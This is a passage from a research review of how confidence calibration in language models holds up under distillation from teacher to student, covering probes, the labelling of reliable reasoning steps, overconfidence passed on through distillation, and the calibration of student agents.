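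The probe is better at recognising questions the model knows than at picking out its right answers to a given question. Among several answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650. In one training example, the model had answered with a confidence of 85 that York was the first British city to be European City of Culture. The correct answer was Glasgow, and the probe lowered the confidence to 66, which is still too high for a wrong answer. Labelling every answer to a question with the probe's average for that question worked slightly better on the other datasets, with an ECE of 0.099.

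### What a stronger teacher passes on

Ordinary distillation from a separate, stronger teacher can pass on the teacher's miscalibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher gave its chosen options on a mathematics test an average probability of 74.5% but got only 44.7% right. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Training the student on probabilities from a probe of the teacher's internal states instead gave 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which reduced the gap between the two from about 21 points to 6.

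A stronger teacher can also help a student judge its own claims. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. To make the training data, they check the claims in each step against search results, and GPT-5 removes or softens any part of the answer that came from unreliable steps. Smaller models then go through on-policy distillation, in which a larger model from the same family corrects both the labels and the text.

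This avoids much of the trouble with copied confidence because the label describes a claim the student has just written, not the teacher's own chance of answering correctly. If the student gives the wrong year for a bridge and the teacher would give the right one, the teacher can give a higher probability to "unreliable", which is the correct label for the student to learn. The student may not be able to tell which of its dates are wrong, but it can learn that its dates for obscure bridges are usually wrong.

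| Model | Before | After training on labelled reasoning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

The scores are averages over five tests of long factual answers. They combine the share of claims that search results support with the number of supported claims. A refusal therefore scores zero, whereas it received full marks on the biography test in the Recall Rewrite study. Distillation did not raise every score. On biographies, Qwen3-8B scored 49.7 before distillation and 49.6 after.

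Luo and colleagues call the labels calibrated, but they test only discrimination. They report that the labels' AUC, a ranking measure like AUROC, was well above that of an untrained model judging the steps. That result doesn't show whether steps labelled reliable are right 95% of the time or 60%. They also don't report the labels' quality before and after distillation, so the gains in the table could come from better answers rather than better judgement of them.

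In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers teaches the teacher to guess, and that this overconfidence passes to the student through distillation. The evidence is thin. The study did not measure confidence, and the evidence comes from students of teachers that the researchers had deliberately altered to make distillation fail. As a sign of overconfidence, they point to a large gap between how often at least one of 16 answers is right and how often the most common answer is right. But over the whole of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, that gap was smaller for the damaged Gemma student (26 points) than for the same model before distillation (37 points).

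Their measurements on normal teachers are more worrying for factual questions. For each question, they compared right and wrong answers written by Qwen3-1.7B and checked which the distillation loss favoured. With a Qwen3-8B teacher, the loss favoured the wrong answer for 36% to 39% of difficult mathematics questions and 60% of questions in SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the SuperGPQA figure was 66%. Such on-policy feedback would often push a student towards a wrong answer.

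### Student agents

For an agent that works through a task in many steps, the useful measure is its chance of finishing the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) surveyed 120 papers and found none that checked whether confidence in finishing the task stays calibrated when a smaller student replaces its teacher. It calls the transfer of calibration to student agents largely untested.

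They give two reasons why a teacher's confidence estimates may be wrong for its student. The student makes different mistakes, so it gets into situations where nobody has checked the teacher's estimates. It is also less capable than the teacher in situations both encounter. Suppose that, after finding the faulty file in a program, a teacher fixes the fault 90% of the time and a student only 50%. An estimate of 0.9 at that point is right for the teacher but much too high for the student. On-policy distillation trains the student on situations that it gets into on its own, which might reduce the first problem, but no study in the survey had tested this.

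The survey also recommends reporting ECE together with a score such as the Brier score and with signed gaps at different stages of a task. In its experiments with agents, averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.
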